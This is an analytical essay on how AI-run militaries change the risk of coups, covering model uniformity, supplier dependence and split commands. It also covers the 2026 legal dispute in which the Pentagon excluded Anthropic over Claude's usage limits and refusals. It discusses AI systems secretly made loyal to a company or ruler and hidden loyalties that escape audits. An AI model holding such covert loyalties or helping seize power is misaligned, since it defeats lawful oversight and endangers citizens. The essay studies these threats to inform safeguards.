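Copies of one AI model also act much more alike than soldiers do. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of refusing an order, the chance that none refuses is about 0.004% when they decide independently, but 99% when they are copies that all make the same decision. A thousand automated soldiers might therefore provide no more protection against a ruler than a single human one.

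The same uniformity could make automated forces much safer than human ones. A model with a 99% chance of refusing an illegal order would leave a plotter a 1% chance of success, and he couldn't improve his odds by choosing the most obedient unit. He would have to change the model or find another. How developers train the model, and who can later alter it, would matter as much as the loyalty of a whole army does now.

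### What would still limit an automated army?

Machines need electricity, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and people provide most of these today. Replacing soldiers may therefore shift the power to refuse from soldiers to technicians and suppliers. If 30 technicians are indispensable and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is 74%, far higher than for 1,000 soldiers. A plotter would still face a 26% chance that at least one refuses.

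Suppliers can't stop a ruler as quickly as soldiers can, however. Suppose that without new parts, 3% of the working machines in an automated force break down each month. After three months 91% of the force would still work, and it would take almost two years to fall to half. A coup can be over within days. Dependence on suppliers could restrain a ruler who has to govern for years, but it would do little to stop him from taking power, and once in power he could force many of those suppliers to work.

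Foreign suppliers are harder to coerce. The most advanced chips come from a few companies in a few countries, so a ruler who seized power in most other countries would need those companies to keep selling to him. A ruler whose country makes its own chips and weapons would be less vulnerable to a cutoff. A ruler could also stockpile parts in advance, though large stockpiles might reveal his plans.

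Institutions can require military AI to obey the law rather than a person. 80,000 Hours proposes training systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, auditing them for hidden loyalties and tightening security so that nobody can tamper with them. It adds that even careful testing might miss hidden loyalties, and that armies afraid of a foreign rival could use systems before anyone had checked them. An unlawful order may also look lawful. A system has to decide whether it is helping to suppress a rebellion or start one, perhaps with only the information its commander gives it.

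Closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to take control of the state's AI, but may make it easier for officials to do so. 80,000 Hours therefore favours sharing access to the best systems with several trusted parties, such as legislators and auditors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each.

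Access to comparable AI wouldn't give other groups comparable force. A newspaper with an excellent model could help to expose a plot but couldn't stop a column of tanks. If most weapons were automated, dividing them among separate commands that use systems from different developers would be a more direct protection. Suppose a plot needs three commands, and each has a 10% chance of joining. The chance that all three join is 0.1% if their decisions are independent, but it may be close to 10% if they all run the same model.

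This protection has limits too. A plot might need only one command to attack and the others to stand aside, which is how small forces have succeeded in the past. Separate commands could also fight each other. Rulers have long used rival forces to guard against coups, and this has often made their armies less effective.

Rivals may also copy the best AI too quickly for any one group to exploit a lead. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may help less with persuasion than some people expect, and that people who hold power now will defend it if they can see what is happening. These are reasons to think a seizure of power is avoidable, but they are weaker if one group can build a decisive lead in secret.

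### Does private wealth become force?

An AI company can raise about as much money as a major country spends on its military in a year. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This was the most any company had raised in this way, and roughly what Britain spent on its armed forces in 2024. Yet Anthropic has no army, and at the time it was asking a court to overturn a decision by the American defence department.

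The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Britain spends that much every year and already has ships, bases, nuclear weapons and trained soldiers from earlier spending. A company that wanted an army would have to pay the fixed costs first, and AI companies have mostly committed their money to chips, data centres and staff. They generally expect to earn more by selling AI than by seizing anything.

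A more basic obstacle is that most of a company's wealth exists only because a state protects it. In the models, an actor can turn any unit of wealth into arms, but a technology company's value consists largely of shares, contracts and patents, which courts enforce. Suppose a company is worth 60 and its government spends 10 on force. If the company could spend all 60 on weapons as effective as the government's, it would win 86% of the time at m = 1. If rebelling wiped out nine tenths of its value, it would have only 6 to spend and would win 38% of the time. Even that overstates its chances, because the government could freeze its bank accounts and arrest its managers before it bought anything.

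Sellers of heavy weapons usually need a government's permission, and a company's own staff and shareholders could also object. People have turned private wealth into private force mainly where governments were weak, as when medieval lords built castles or Colombian paramilitaries controlled whole regions.

AI could weaken some of these obstacles. A company with few human employees would have fewer people to persuade, and one whose AI could design and run factories might depend less on weapons suppliers. Governments may also come to depend on companies for much of their tax revenue, which they would put at risk by confronting them. But no company earns even 1% of the world's income today, according to 80,000 Hours.

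A company that supplies a government's military AI might not need an army of its own. If it had secretly made the systems loyal to itself, or could change them without the government's knowledge, it would control force that the government had paid for. This would be much cheaper than buying weapons and much harder to detect.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it treated a developer's influence over a military AI model as a danger to national security. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. Hegseth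 made the formal declaration on 3 March, and the department later ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises this timeline from the appeal court's opinion.

The government relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results on them. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in its challenge under the first. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling meant the department could reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but couldn't punish the company for refusing by telling other contractors to stop doing unrelated business with it.

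On 25 September, an appeal court in Washington upheld the decision under the second law by two votes to one. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, that law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, whereas the first concerns adversaries. The majority therefore didn't require evidence that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

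The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version it supplied after deployment. The court still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which adds that Anthropic had since resolved the earlier refusals.

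A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. In October it asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, and in November the government asked the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

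Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risk of concentrated power, but it can support opposite worries. A model that refuses some orders could protect citizens as a reluctant soldier does. But if an army's weapons stop working when a private company objects, that company's unelected managers partly control the army. The court treated the possibility of refusal as a danger to military operations, and didn't have to decide whether an army should contain something that can refuse.

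A supplier's refusal is also a much weaker check than a soldier's if the government can use another supplier. One refusal stops a plan that needs every one of 1,000 people, but a government that needs only one of five suppliers is stopped only if all five refuse. If each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, the government would fail to find a willing supplier only about 3% of the time. A law restricting how the armed forces use AI would apply whichever supplier they chose, but someone would still have to enforce it against the government that commands those forces.
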